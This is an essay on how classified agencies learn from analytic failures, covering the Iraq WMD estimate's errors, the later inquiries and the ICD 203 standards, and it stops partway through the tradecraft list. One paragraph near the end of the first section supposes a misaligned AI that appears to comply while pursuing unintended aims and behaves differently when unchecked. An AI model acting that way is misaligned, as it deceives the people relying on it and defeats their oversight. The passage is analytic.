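# How classified institutions learn from analytic failures, and whether that carries over to AI incidents

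## What is an analytic failure, and how does secrecy affect learning from one?

Intelligence agencies collect information that other governments and groups want to keep hidden, and use it to write judgments for policymakers. In the United States, these agencies are known as the intelligence community, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates their work. An analytic failure is a judgment that was wrong, or far too confident, at least partly because of how analysts handled the evidence. Most professions learn from such errors with the help of outsiders who notice them, but intelligence agencies hide their work from nearly all of those outsiders.

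### From raw report to finished judgment

Intelligence work begins with the collection of satellite images, intercepted communications and accounts from human sources. Each item is called a raw report, and it may be false. Analysts compare the reports with each other and with what they already know, then write down what is probably happening, what may come next and how sure they are. Their methods are called tradecraft. Other agencies that follow the subject then read and debate the draft, a stage called coordination, and the finished product goes to a policymaker on paper or in a briefing. According to ODNI, the intelligence community "does not make policy recommendations."

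The most formal product is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agencies' joint judgment on one question. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agencies first receive terms of reference, which define the issues and divide up the drafting. One or more analysts write a draft, senior officials from all the agencies coordinate it, sometimes at great length, and the agency heads and the Director of National Intelligence consider the result. The process also formally provides for dissent. Sherman Kent, who for years ran the office that produced the estimates, set out the rules in *The Law and Custom of the National Intelligence Estimate* (1976). The estimate belonged to the Director of Central Intelligence, then the head of the community. The other intelligence chiefs could not outvote him, but he could not make them agree, so a chief who disagreed put his own view in a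 footnote.

A dozen agencies may endorse a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) without each taking a fresh look at the evidence. In *Issues for the US Intelligence Community*, Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that the drafters of an NIE are usually the same analysts whose earlier work it draws on, and that preparing one consists mainly of compiling old judgments and debating the points of disagreement.

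Compartmentation limits each secret to named people who need it, even among those with security clearances. Kent gives an example from January 1951, when his office wrote a paper on holding a beachhead in South Korea. Military colleagues objected that American forces were not an intelligence office's concern, and the compromise was to show the paper to very few people. Regular readers of the numbered NIE series would have noticed a gap in their files and telephoned to ask for the missing document, so the office made the paper the first in a new series. Cleared officials who might have disputed the paper's judgment did not know that it existed.

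### A wrong outcome and a bad judgment

Suppose an analyst gives an 80 percent chance that a government will sign a treaty, and the government does not sign. If the analyst's probabilities are sound, that should happen one time in five. Compare an overconfident colleague, for whom only 60 percent of the events rated "80 percent" take place. The sound analyst misses with probability 0.2 and the overconfident one with probability 0.4, so a single miss favours the suspicion of overconfidence by a mere two to one. Ten forecasts do not settle the matter either. The overconfident analyst will miss four of them on average, but the sound one will miss four or more about 12 percent of the time. With fifty forecasts the picture clears: the overconfident analyst misses twenty on average, and the sound one would do that badly about once in a thousand such runs. (This assumes that the forecasts are independent,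 which fifty judgments about the same dictator are not.)

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, and only scoring a series of forecasts can show it. Scoring requires probabilities stated as numbers, or at least in words with agreed meanings. Kent found that his colleagues disagreed about the meaning of "serious possibility", which a 1951 estimate had used to describe a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia. When he asked what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 1:4 to 4:1, or 20 to 80 percent (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018, *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*).

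A high accuracy rate can also mean little. Abbot Smith, Kent's deputy, figured that nearly twenty years of estimates contained at least 25,000 judgments. He wrote in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* that even if 95 percent of them proved right, this would be no cause for pride, because most were too easy. He compared such a record to a major league baseball team's average against a weak sandlot team.

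Some analytic faults can be identified without checking whether the conclusion was right. Kerr and colleagues found that, before the Iraq war, clandestine reports too often described the same source in different ways, which led analysts to believe they had more independent confirmation than they did. That would have been bad handling of evidence even if Iraq had turned out to have the weapons.

Anyone who reviews a failure already knows the outcome, and this knowledge distorts the review. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a past event as more predictable than it was. Richards Heuer, a CIA officer who brought psychological research into intelligence training, summarized experiments on this bias in a chapter that the CIA (1999) published. In one experiment, groups of twenty people read a 150-word account of the fighting between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814 and estimated the chance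 of four possible outcomes. People who did not know the outcome put the chance of a British victory at 33.8 percent. People who had read that the British won, and were asked how likely this had been beforehand, put it at 57.2 percent. Reading that the Gurkhas had won likewise raised the estimate for a Gurkha victory from 21.3 to 38.4 percent. Across six such experiments with 547 people, being told that an outcome had occurred roughly doubled its perceived probability.

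Analysts looking back on their own work overestimate how accurate it was. Another experiment asked 119 people to estimate the probabilities of possible results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to Peking and Moscow. Three to six months later, 84 percent remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened. So the analyst wrongly remembers having half expected the event, and the investigator wrongly thinks it was obvious. The subjects were students, but the CIA chapter also reports a small, untidy check on real analysts that had similar results.

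Warning people about hindsight bias did not help them, but making them argue for a different outcome does seem to. The National Research Council's *Learning and Evaluation* (2011), part of a study of what behavioural science could offer intelligence agencies, cites an experiment in which physicians had to list reasons why each of several diagnoses might have been correct before they judged what they would have thought without knowing the correct one. This reduced the bias. Heuer similarly suggests that investigators ask whether the opposite outcome, had it occurred, would have looked predictable from the same information.

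### The learning loop under secrecy

An organisation learns from a failure in four steps, which form a learning loop. Someone detects the error, someone diagnoses its cause, and the organisation corrects its practice and then verifies that the correction works. Secrecy damages each step differently and leaves different parts of each intact.

Detecting an analytic failure depends on ground truth, meaning later knowledge of the facts against which a judgment can be checked. People learn from prompt, unambiguous feedback, and the National Research Council notes that well-calibrated experts, such as meteorologists and professional horse-race handicappers, get a great deal of it. Intelligence analysts often get none. Kent recalled that when his office tried to check its old estimates, too often the only yardstick was "just another estimate." Much of this lack of feedback comes from the target's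 secrecy rather than the agency's own, and some of it has nothing to do with secrecy. A 1955 estimate predicted that Brazil would move further to the left, but the United States then sent substantial economic aid and Brazil kept to a moderate course, so nobody can say how wrong the forecast was.

The agency's own secrecy keeps outside critics from checking its work. A university specialist who could spot a mistranslated decree never sees the paragraph that relies on it. But the agency still has its archive, which preserves dated judgments in their original wording, so reviewers don't have to rely on memory. Between 1955 and about 1962, the US agencies used this record to review more than 200 estimates in a series of "validity studies". *How Good Is Your Batting Average?* (Marchio, 2016) reconstructs the history of these studies. Most of them found the main conclusions sound. Still, a long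 study on the Soviet Union, covering more than 80 estimates, listed three "truly serious" errors, among them the failure to foresee the changes in Soviet policy after Stalin's death or even to hint at the upheavals in Eastern Europe in 1956.

An archive holds only what somebody wrote down, however, so a tally of its judgments leaves out events that analysts missed completely. In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which produces the government's agreed assessments, reviewed 36 of its own papers on communist intentions. It counted 25 as correct, three as incorrect and eight as not yet proved incorrect. Riehle (2025) points out in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* that the committee had also completely missed the Berlin blockade of 1948 and the North Korean invasion of 1950.

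Secrecy hinders diagnosis mainly by preventing replication. In open science, a rival group can take the same data and check whether the conclusion follows. Nobody without access can do this with classified evidence, and compartments keep even cleared analysts from comparing notes, so two of them may rely on the same bad source without knowing it. But official investigators have powers that academic critics lack. A congressional committee can compel testimony, and cleared reviewers can read the whole file and question the people who wrote the judgment. Kerr's group, four former senior intelligence officers, wrote two classified reports on the Iraq analysis before the public one. Such reviewers know where to look, but they come from the profession they are reviewing and may share its blind spots.

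A closed hierarchy has an advantage in correcting failures because it can order every analyst to work differently, as the intelligence community did with its analytic standards, Intelligence Community Directive 203. But the order may not be a good one. Mandel and Tetlock argue that the community's favourite remedies, step-by-step techniques for weighing evidence, spread because influential insiders endorsed them, not because anyone had shown that they work. Heuer, who devised one of the best-known techniques, wrote in 2010 that he would be inclined to ignore a test that did not replicate exactly how analysts use the technique, and to stick with his "common sense judgment." Secrecy is a poor excuse for the lack of evidence, since the techniques appear in published handbooks and researchers can test them on unclassified problems.

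Verification suffers most. Medicine shows why this step matters. The National Research Council notes that doctors had long used right-heart catheterization as standard practice when a rigorous study found that it increased deaths. Such a study requires counting outcomes, which the intelligence community has repeatedly started and then stopped doing. The validity studies lapsed around 1962, to Kent's relief. In the 1970s the agencies kept a running score of political forecasts for one year, then gave up because half of the events never resolved either way. Marchio finds in *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (2026) that many of that decade's reforms disappeared and that the agencies had to rediscover them after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the Iraq war.

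Agencies can score themselves in private. Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, has said that the agency tracks how well its judgments stand up and that the numbers look like fielding percentages in baseball, not batting averages. Fielding percentages are normally well above 90 percent, so he is claiming a very high success rate. Without the list of judgments, an outsider cannot tell whether they were hard or easy to get right.

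### Are failures inevitable?

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable, however an organisation reforms itself. He wrote that evidence is ambiguous until the event has happened, judgment is ambivalent, and reforms fade over time. Leaders also often dismiss correct estimates, which better analysis can't prevent. In his view, the usual remedies, such as devil's advocates, worst-case analysis and reorganisation, are either impractical for busy leaders or create new problems while solving old ones.

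His notes give examples of the last point. The Israeli command rated an attack as more likely in May 1973 than in October. None came in May. The chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility over the false alarm and could not persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right and war broke out. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, leaders went wrong partly by trusting the latest raw reports over finished analysis. In October 1973, officials made the opposite mistake, disregarding warning signs because finished analysis had played down the chance of war. A general rule does not help much here, because one that prevented either mistake would invite the other.

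*Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz, 2024) draws a paradox from this argument, which is that accurate signals are always in the intelligence pipeline before a major failure, yet failures still happen. Hindsight bias makes this somewhat less puzzling, since a signal that stands out after a failure may have looked like all the others before it.

Mandel and Tetlock are more hopeful than Betts, though they agree that remedies can backfire. Training that warns analysts only against overconfidence may make them underconfident, and studies have found underconfidence in strategic forecasts. Mandel and Tetlock propose that agencies first measure their accuracy. An agency that knows which way its analysts err can adjust their probabilities to match the record. It can also average several analysts' estimates so that random errors cancel. They argue that the stakes justify the expense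 even if the gain is tiny. By that logic, cutting the chance of a trillion-dollar mistake by one in a hundred thousand is worth ten million dollars.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. A perfectly calibrated agency would still be wrong on one in five of its 80 percent judgments, so failures can be inevitable even as their rate falls. According to Dujmovic's (2007) review of *Enemies of Intelligence*, Betts came to accept that marginal gains are possible, and he also held that analysts can be wrong for the right reasons. The size of the possible gains remains in dispute. Mandel and Tetlock draw much of their evidence from forecasting tournaments, where every question has a clear answer by a set date, and they concede that methods that work there may work less well in practice. Their case is strongest where outcomes become known, and it offers no remedy when a leader reads a correct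 estimate and ignores it.

Secrecy can also make it harder to learn from errors by AI systems that agencies use, because few people can notice an error and even fewer can compare it with errors elsewhere. An unreliable AI system makes mistakes that serve no aim, such as inventing a source or missing a document, and scoring a series of its answers can expose the problem. A misaligned AI system pursues aims that its developer and user did not intend, possibly while appearing to comply, so a good score may be weak evidence of how it will behave when nobody is checking.

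## How did US agencies find out why they were wrong about Iraq's weapons?

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate titled *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Those weapons were central to the public case for invading Iraq the following March, but nobody found them after the invasion.

### What the agencies judged and what the searchers found

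The agencies judged with moderate confidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program and, if left alone, would probably have a weapon by the end of the decade. They had high confidence that it possessed biological and chemical weapons. They believed it had mobile plants for making more biological weapons. They also thought it had resumed making mustard gas and three nerve agents and probably held 100 to 500 metric tons of chemical agents, much of it produced in the previous year.

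The Iraq Survey Group, which led the search after the invasion, inspected suspect sites, read captured documents and questioned Iraqi scientists. It concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991, and had got rid of its biological weapons by 1992. It found no mobile weapons plants. Two captured trailers that the CIA had described as probable plants were almost certainly built to make hydrogen. The agencies had been right that Iraq was deploying missiles that could fly beyond the United Nations' 150-kilometre limit.

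Few intelligence estimates are checked this thoroughly, since this check required an invasion. Even so, the search produced firmer evidence about Iraq's weapons than about Saddam Hussein's intentions. The searchers interviewed 30 of about 60 key chemical weapons scientists and could not account for hundreds of munitions made before 1991. They also judged that Saddam meant to resume chemical weapons work once sanctions ended.

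Much of what the public knows about why the agencies were wrong comes from the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman, a federal appeals judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator. In the covering letter to its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), the commission told President Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their prewar judgments. The report's chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, traces the errors to an assumption that had once been reasonable. After the Gulf War of 1991, the agencies discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than they had believed, and analysts did not want to be fooled again. By 2002 they were in effect demanding proof that Iraq had no weapons, and they took missing evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding them well.

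### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of high-strength aluminium alloy, and they obtained samples from a shipment seized overseas. CIA analysts concluded that the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. Experts at the Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear laboratories, thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely to be bodies for the Nasser 81, an 81-millimetre artillery rocket. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with the Energy experts.

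The evidence that the tubes were for rockets was good, and most of it was easy to get. Iraq's Nasser 81 rocket used tubes of the same alloy and exactly the same dimensions, and Iraq had declared the alloy to international inspectors in 1996. The Department of Energy published the dimensions in August 2001. Yet the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's designated experts on conventional weapons, called rocket use "highly unlikely", and its two main rocket analysts later said they had not known the Nasser's measurements. According to the WMD Commission, a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The CIA rejected the idea in September 2002 because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

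The order also looked too large for a centrifuge program. With tubes this narrow, Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 machines to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, and the Department of Energy pointed out that no country seeking a bomb had ever run so many. The CIA's side had better evidence in the manufacturing tolerances Iraq demanded, which were tighter than such rockets seemed to need. After the war, the searchers attributed this partly to engineers who feared their superiors and tightened the specifications in the hope of making the rockets more accurate. The price was weaker evidence. The estimate's drafters thought that paying up to $17.50 a tube showed how much Iraq wanted them, but an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 for a tube without the tight tolerances.

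The dissenters were right and qualified, and they stated their view in the estimate itself. They lost partly because the Army centre's opinion made the CIA more confident. Every agency also agreed that the tubes *could* work in a centrifuge, and many analysts came to assume that Iraq was buying them for that purpose. At the meeting to coordinate the estimate, the agencies responsible for intercepted communications and satellite images backed the CIA too, though neither specialised in rockets or centrifuges.

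The Department of Energy rejected the argument about the tubes but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. It relied partly on reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Niger, which no other agency gave much weight. Its analyst later told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq wasn't rebuilding the program. That left the State Department's intelligence bureau as the only dissenter on the main nuclear judgment.

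By then it was hard to see what could have changed the majority's mind. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story and counted it as further support for the centrifuge theory. But Iraq would have said so whether or not it was true, so the statement should have changed their confidence in the theory very little in either direction.

### Curveball

The judgment about mobile biological weapons plants rested almost entirely on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, which collected intelligence from human sources for the Pentagon and circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The foreign service would not give the Americans regular access to him and said, among other things, that he spoke no English. An American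 official did meet him once, in May 2000, to check whether he had been exposed to a biological agent, and found that he spoke excellent English and appeared to have a hangover.

Nobody took responsibility for checking whether the source, known as Curveball, was honest. The Pentagon's collectors told the WMD Commission that they were only a "conduit" and that analysts decided whether a source was credible. Analysts at WINPAC, the CIA's centre for weapons analysis, could judge whether his account was technically plausible, and it was, but a well-informed liar could also have given a plausible account. When satellite images showed a wall across the path he said the trailers used, analysts set this aside, speculating that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive US intelligence. In April 2002 a second foreign intelligence service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators,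 although it was inclined to believe much of what he said.

At about the time the estimate went to press, the chief of the CIA division that dealt with the foreign service received a blunter warning over lunch. He had asked the service's representative for access to Curveball. By the chief's account, the representative answered that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator, and that the service would deny this if anyone asked officially. The chief says he told three offices, but he thought the matter was "no big deal" because he assumed the agencies had other sources and could not imagine that Curveball was "it."

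On 19 December 2002 an assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, called a meeting to settle the question. One of the division's managers argued that nobody had vetted Curveball and that the supposed corroboration showed only that he had visited a place, not that he knew of any weapons work there. A WINPAC analyst replied that Curveball's reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The assistant regarded the analyst as the "master" of the case and played down the doubts in the summary he wrote the next day. The manager says she then went to James Pavitt, the head of operations, who told her that analysts should make such judgments. Pavitt does not remember the conversation but says he would have agreed with that view.

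In late January 2003 the division received a draft of Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council, scheduled for 5 February. The division chief says he struck out the material from Curveball, warned McLaughlin in person, and mentioned the problem to the CIA's director, George Tenet, by telephone the night before the speech. McLaughlin does not remember any warning, and Tenet says he and the chief did not discuss Curveball. The WMD Commission could not fully reconcile these accounts. It was confident that doubts had reached McLaughlin in some form, but found no evidence that anyone had passed them to Powell. It also noticed that the criticism grew milder when people wrote it down and as it moved up the hierarchy.

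Compartmentation made this worse. The operations officers knew the source was shaky but not how much depended on him. The CIA gave its own biological weapons analysts the messages about his behaviour but did not share them with analysts at other agencies, who therefore had less reason to question the estimate.

After the invasion, CIA analysts working in Iraq exposed Curveball. His former supervisors, friends and family said that he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret program had begun. He was also abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have been present at an accident that killed twelve workers. By the end of October 2003 the analysts had told the head of the Survey Group that Curveball's reporting was "all false," but the CIA did not withdraw it until May 2004. Some analysts blamed the delay on managers who worried about how a retreat would look. The agency's inspector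 general gave other reasons, including that the CIA wanted to let the search finish and to question Curveball directly first.

### Tanker trucks

In the spring of 2002, satellite images of Iraqi ammunition depots showed a distinctive type of tanker truck that Iraq had used with chemical weapons in the late 1980s and during the Gulf War. Analysts took the trucks as evidence that chemical weapons were at the depots. Because there were so many shipments, they inferred that Iraq had already issued the weapons to its forces, and therefore that it had restarted production within the past year. After the war, imagery analysts looked again at one of the most suspicious sites and concluded that they had been watching ordinary maintenance and supply work. Such trucks might have carried water, for instance to fight fires.

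The WMD Commission called this stacking of judgments "layering". Suppose each of the three inferences has an 80 percent chance of being right, given that the one before it is right. The chance that all three are right is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. But an analyst who treats each inference as settled before making the next will feel 80 percent sure of the conclusion.

Analysts also thought that the truck traffic had increased since March 2002. That month, the United States expanded its satellite coverage of Baghdad and suspected weapons sites, and coverage of Iraqi weapons targets more than doubled over 2001 and 2002. If trucks visit a depot at a steady rate and satellites photograph it twice as often, about twice as many pictures will show trucks. Dividing the sightings by the number of pictures would correct for this, but it requires earlier pictures for comparison, and satellites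 had not regularly photographed the Al Musayyib barracks, one of the key sites, before spring 2002. Some analysts did not know that the coverage had changed.

Confidence in one weapons judgment also raised confidence in others. Some chemical weapons analysts doubted that Iraq had large stockpiles, but reports of hidden biological weapons plants made them more confident. One CIA analyst said that "much of the CW [chemical warfare] confidence" was "built on the BW [biological warfare] confidence". Curveball's invented trailers therefore helped to convince analysts who worked on chemical weapons. Compartments hid other warning signs. One source reported on Iraq's nuclear, biological, chemical and missile programs, which was suspicious because the regime kept such programs apart. Nobody noticed this because each working-level analyst saw only the reports in his or her own field.

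### How the doubts dropped out of the text

In December 2000 the agencies wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested that Iraq had produced biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. Less than two years later, they wrote in the estimate with high confidence that Iraq "has" biological weapons, and attributed their information on the mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources". Curveball had supplied about 100 reports on those plants, and three other people had supplied one each. The Pentagon's collectors had already declared one of those three a fabricator in May 2002. They sent out a notice but did not withdraw his report or attach the notice to it, so analysts had to remember the warning and recognise which report it concerned.

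The drafters also called Curveball "credible". According to the WMD Commission, they apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible, which a policymaker would have been unlikely to realize.

Some of the doubts about chemical weapons did survive. The drafters admitted to having "little specific information" on the stockpile in the same sentence that put it at 100 to 500 metric tons. The low end of that range came from the high end of a 1999 estimate of 10 to 100 tons, which was based on gaps in Iraq's accounting for old weapons. Nobody had found a stockpile between the two estimates.

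The public and the president got versions that expressed even less doubt. The CIA released an unclassified version of the estimate a week before Congress was due to vote on the use of force. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) describes misrepresentation by the intelligence community itself as a third factor, alongside the original errors and the misuse of intelligence by others. The WMD Commission told Bush that his daily briefings were also flawed, because they had attention-grabbing headlines and repeated questionable data. When several briefings rely on one source, readers can easily mistake them for separate confirmations.

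### Insiders and outsiders investigate

Kerr and colleagues, the retired intelligence officers who reviewed the Iraq analysis for the CIA, were closer than the other reviewers to the people they judged. Their first report documented what the agencies had said before the war without commenting on its accuracy. Their public report appeared in July 2004, after more than two years of work. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which belongs to a separate branch of government, published a report that same month. It focused on the agencies' assessments and left it to a later investigation to examine whether officials' public statements had matched the intelligence. In Britain, the Butler review, a committee of senior public figures reporting to Parliament, also finished in July 2004. It covered some policy questions too, since the British system separates intelligence assessment from policy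 less sharply than the American system does.

The Silberman-Robb commission was the longest of the later inquiries, running from February 2004 to the end of March 2005. Bush appointed it, which limited its independence, but it had what it called "unfettered access" to documents, including articles from the president's daily briefings. Its members and staff interviewed hundreds of current and former officials, and it also used the Senate and British reports. Its mandate did not cover how policymakers had used the intelligence.

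According to the Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence*, the commission mostly repeated the Senate committee's review of the evidence, but added details such as a long account of Curveball. That account showed that CIA officers had argued about him for months before Powell spoke, and that the system had failed to pass their doubts upward.

The insiders, Kerr and colleagues, had already identified the untested assumptions. They added that the estimate's three drafters worked on separate sections and had only three weeks, which made consistent standards for evidence nearly impossible. They also noticed a problem outside the commission's mandate: policymakers had listened to the agencies on weapons, where the agencies were wrong, but had apparently paid little attention to their correct forecasts of how Iraq's ethnic and tribal groups would react after Saddam.

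Nearly every important fact in the commission's account was known to someone in the government before the war. The Department of Energy knew the size of the rocket tubes, the imagery agency knew that coverage had increased, the Pentagon's collectors knew that one source was a fabricator, and a CIA division distrusted another source. The investigators had hindsight, but their great advantage was that they could read material from all of these compartments.

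People without American clearances could help too, when they got the evidence. In October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome documents about a supposed uranium deal between Iraq and Niger. The State Department's intelligence bureau soon doubted them, but the CIA had still not checked whether they were authentic when Bush referred to African uranium in his State of the Union address in January 2003. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear programs, examined copies and immediately concluded that they were forgeries. One document gave the date of a meeting as "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that day was a Friday.

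Ellen Laipson, a former vice chair of the National Intelligence Council, which produces the estimates, thought the Robb-Silberman commission had undervalued outsiders such as the UN weapons inspectors. In the Arms Control Association's *The Robb-Silberman Report, Intelligence, and Nonproliferation*, she argued that by the mid-to-late 1990s the inspectors knew more about Iraq than any single government did, and had begun to doubt that large stockpiles remained. American analysts had little new information to contradict them but were inclined to be more suspicious than a UN body. If she is right, the inspectors' reports were one of the best means available for correcting the American estimates.

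### Did anyone press the analysts?

The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the prewar judgments. Analysts all told the commission that they had never altered a conclusion because of pressure. But it accepted that they had worked amid intense interest from policymakers and in a climate that discouraged scepticism.

Laipson objected that the commission had set too narrow a test. Agencies reward analysts for working well with policymakers, and senior officials in the administration openly disdained views that did not match their own. An analyst in that position may learn which judgments are worth writing without ever being ordered to change one. The Arms Control Association reported that three Democratic senators went further and said officials had pressed analysts by repeatedly asking them to revise their judgments. The Department of Energy analyst's remark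 about not wanting to come out against the nuclear judgment before the war is also hard to reconcile with the finding, although he denied that anyone had pressed his department to agree.

Interviews are a weak way to find out whether analysts felt pressured. When a Senate staff member told Richard Kerr that the committee could not find anyone who had felt pushed, Kerr answered, "Maybe they are wiser than to come talk to you." His group left open whether the climate had contributed to the errors.

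In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), the political scientist Robert Jervis used comparisons to test whether political pressure caused the error. He argued that American pressure was not necessary to produce it, because the intelligence services of countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had active weapons programs. The CIA's theory that Iraq wanted aluminum tubes for centrifuges dates from the spring of 2001, before there was much pressure. The US agencies also kept saying, under strong pressure, that they had no credible evidence of a working partnership between Saddam and al-Qaeda. These comparisons make it unlikely that pressure created the basic belief about Iraq's weapons. They are much weaker evidence against an effect on confidence, and Jervis thought that the political atmosphere had encouraged excessive certainty and discouraged anyone from reopening the question.

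### Would better analysis have reached the right answer?

Jervis, who had also studied the failure for the government, published an early version of his critique in 2006. He thought the official inquiries reasoned backwards, assuming that the methods must have been bad because the answer was wrong. He also criticised them for making the same mistakes in method as the analysts, above all neglecting comparisons. One complaint was that analysts agreed with each other too readily. Even if they did, this would not explain the failure if analysts agree just as readily when they are right. Checking that would require examining successes as well.

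The commission also studied a success in Libya, where the agencies had been largely right about the nuclear and chemical programs. A fair test of what caused the Iraq failure would be to check whether the analysts working on Libya had also relied on old assumptions, trusted thin sources or explained away contrary evidence. If they had, those habits would look less like the cause of the failure and more like the analysts' normal way of working, which sometimes leads to correct judgments.

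Jervis's main conclusion was that better analysis would have made the judgments less certain but not fundamentally different. No prominent observer, including opponents of the war and analysts in the Arab world, had described Saddam's behaviour much as people now understand it. Saddam had used chemical weapons and hidden his weapons programs before, and he was obstructing inspectors even at the risk of being overthrown, so he appeared to be hiding something.

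Without Curveball and the trucks, analysts would probably have fallen back on their late-1990s view of Iraq's biological and chemical weapons, which was that Iraq had kept some old weapons and could quickly make more. That view was also wrong, but the WMD Commission called the belief that Iraq retained a chemical weapons capability reasonable. It faulted the agencies mainly for going beyond that belief and for hiding how little they knew.

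The nuclear judgment is a harder case for Jervis, because better work might well have reversed the conclusion. In December 2000 the agencies still agreed that Iraq did not appear to have taken major steps to rebuild its program, and the tubes changed their minds. Whether the tubes fitted a known rocket was a technical question that they could have answered correctly at the time. The State Department's bureau had the same estimate in front of it and concluded that the evidence showed "at most, a limited" effort.

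Before the war, one source also hinted at the real explanation, saying that Iraq would never admit to having no weapons of mass destruction because doing so would be suicide in the Middle East. Several others said that Iraq had none. Collectors tended to dismiss such reports as disinformation. One cannot blame them for not believing every such source, but the estimate's readers might have benefited from learning of the possibility.

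Even a more cautious estimate might not have prevented the invasion. Jervis doubted that any honest reading of the available intelligence would have changed the decision. According to the blog post *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, neither Bush nor his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, read the whole estimate at the time, and the public campaign for war had begun before the agencies wrote it.

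### What changed, and did it work?

The WMD Commission made 74 recommendations and believed that the president could carry out all but a handful of them without new legislation. Congress had already created the post of Director of National Intelligence in December 2004, while the commission was still working. In June 2005 the White House announced that it accepted 70 of the recommendations. The FBI then combined its national security work in a single branch, and the government opened a centre to coordinate intelligence on weapons proliferation. The agencies also adopted common analytic standards, known as ICD 203.

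A count of accepted recommendations measures what the agencies decided, though, not whether their later estimates improved. Laipson pointed out that the agencies had long ago accepted many of the ideas, such as consulting outside experts, and had at least partly put them into practice before the failure. Adopting them again would not show that they worked.

The fix for handling fabricated reports is easier to judge. By March 2005 the Pentagon's collectors had begun to reissue a discredited source's reports with a warning or recall notice attached, and the CIA's director was working on a similar procedure for all the agencies. This addresses the fault that had let a known fabricator's claims into the estimate. Checking whether it worked would mean counting the finished papers that still relied on withdrawn reports. The agencies could not easily do this because, according to the WMD Commission,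 they still had no electronic way to trace which sources had gone into which papers. The CIA had also not yet published a correction on the aluminium tubes, although its analysts now agreed that the tubes had most likely been for rockets.

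## What do the US analytic standards (ICD 203) require, and have they improved accuracy?

ICD 203, the set of common standards that the agencies adopted after the Iraq failure, covers how analysts describe sources, state uncertainty and argue for a judgment. Officials grade finished papers against these standards. A good grade shows that a paper is well argued, and the hope is that well-argued papers are also more often right.

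### From the 2004 Act to the current text

Much of this predates the WMD Commission. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then CIA director, issued analytic standards that later ones built on. According to CENTRA Technology's *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards* (2020), a report on an ODNI-sponsored conference, the government did not start a program to grade products until 2006.

The legal basis for the standards is the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004, which requires ODNI to make a person or office responsible for ensuring that finished products are timely, objective, independent of political considerations, based on all available sources and consistent with proper tradecraft. The WMD Commission did not report until March 2005, so it could influence how ODNI carried out the Act but not what the Act said, although the Belfer Center (2024) describes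 the Act as incorporating findings of both that commission and the 9/11 Commission. The Senate committee's July 2004 report on Iraq was early enough to influence the Act.

Mike McConnell, the Director of National Intelligence, issued the first version of ICD 203 on 21 June 2007, according to a report from the time, FAS's *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX*. That version had eight tradecraft standards. The agencies added a ninth, on charts and other visual material, after President Obama began receiving his briefings on an iPad. A later director, James Clapper, signed the revised directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), on 2 January 2015, and it is still the core text.

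ODNI has since made two technical amendments. One, from December 2022, made the analytic ombuds, who hears analysts' complaints, a separate position. The other requires agency heads to ensure analysts receive yearly training on the standards, as Congress had required in a December 2022 law. Previously, agencies only had to cover the standards in their training programs.

ICD 203 had no successor as of July 2026, judging by *Intelligence Community Directives*, a list of publicly known directives kept by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). A newer sourcing standard, from December 2024, covers how officers should cite AI-generated reports and services, including generative AI, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also known as ICD 505, requires agencies to tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they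 receive, unless operations, source protection or security prevent it. Under the directive, staff remain accountable for analysis that draws on AI, and agencies must design their AI systems so that staff can still meet ICD 203.

### What the standards require

The five general standards follow the 2004 Act almost word for word. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, and based on all available sources, and it must meet the tradecraft standards. There are nine of these:

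1. Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods.
2. Express and explain the uncertainty in major judgments.
3. Distinguish the underlying intelligence from the analyst's assumptions and judgments.
4. Analyse alternatives, meaning other plausible explanations or outcomes.
5. Show why the analysis matters to its readers and what it implies.
6. Argue clearly and logically, with the main message at the start.
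7. Explain whether a judgment has changed since earlier products, and why.
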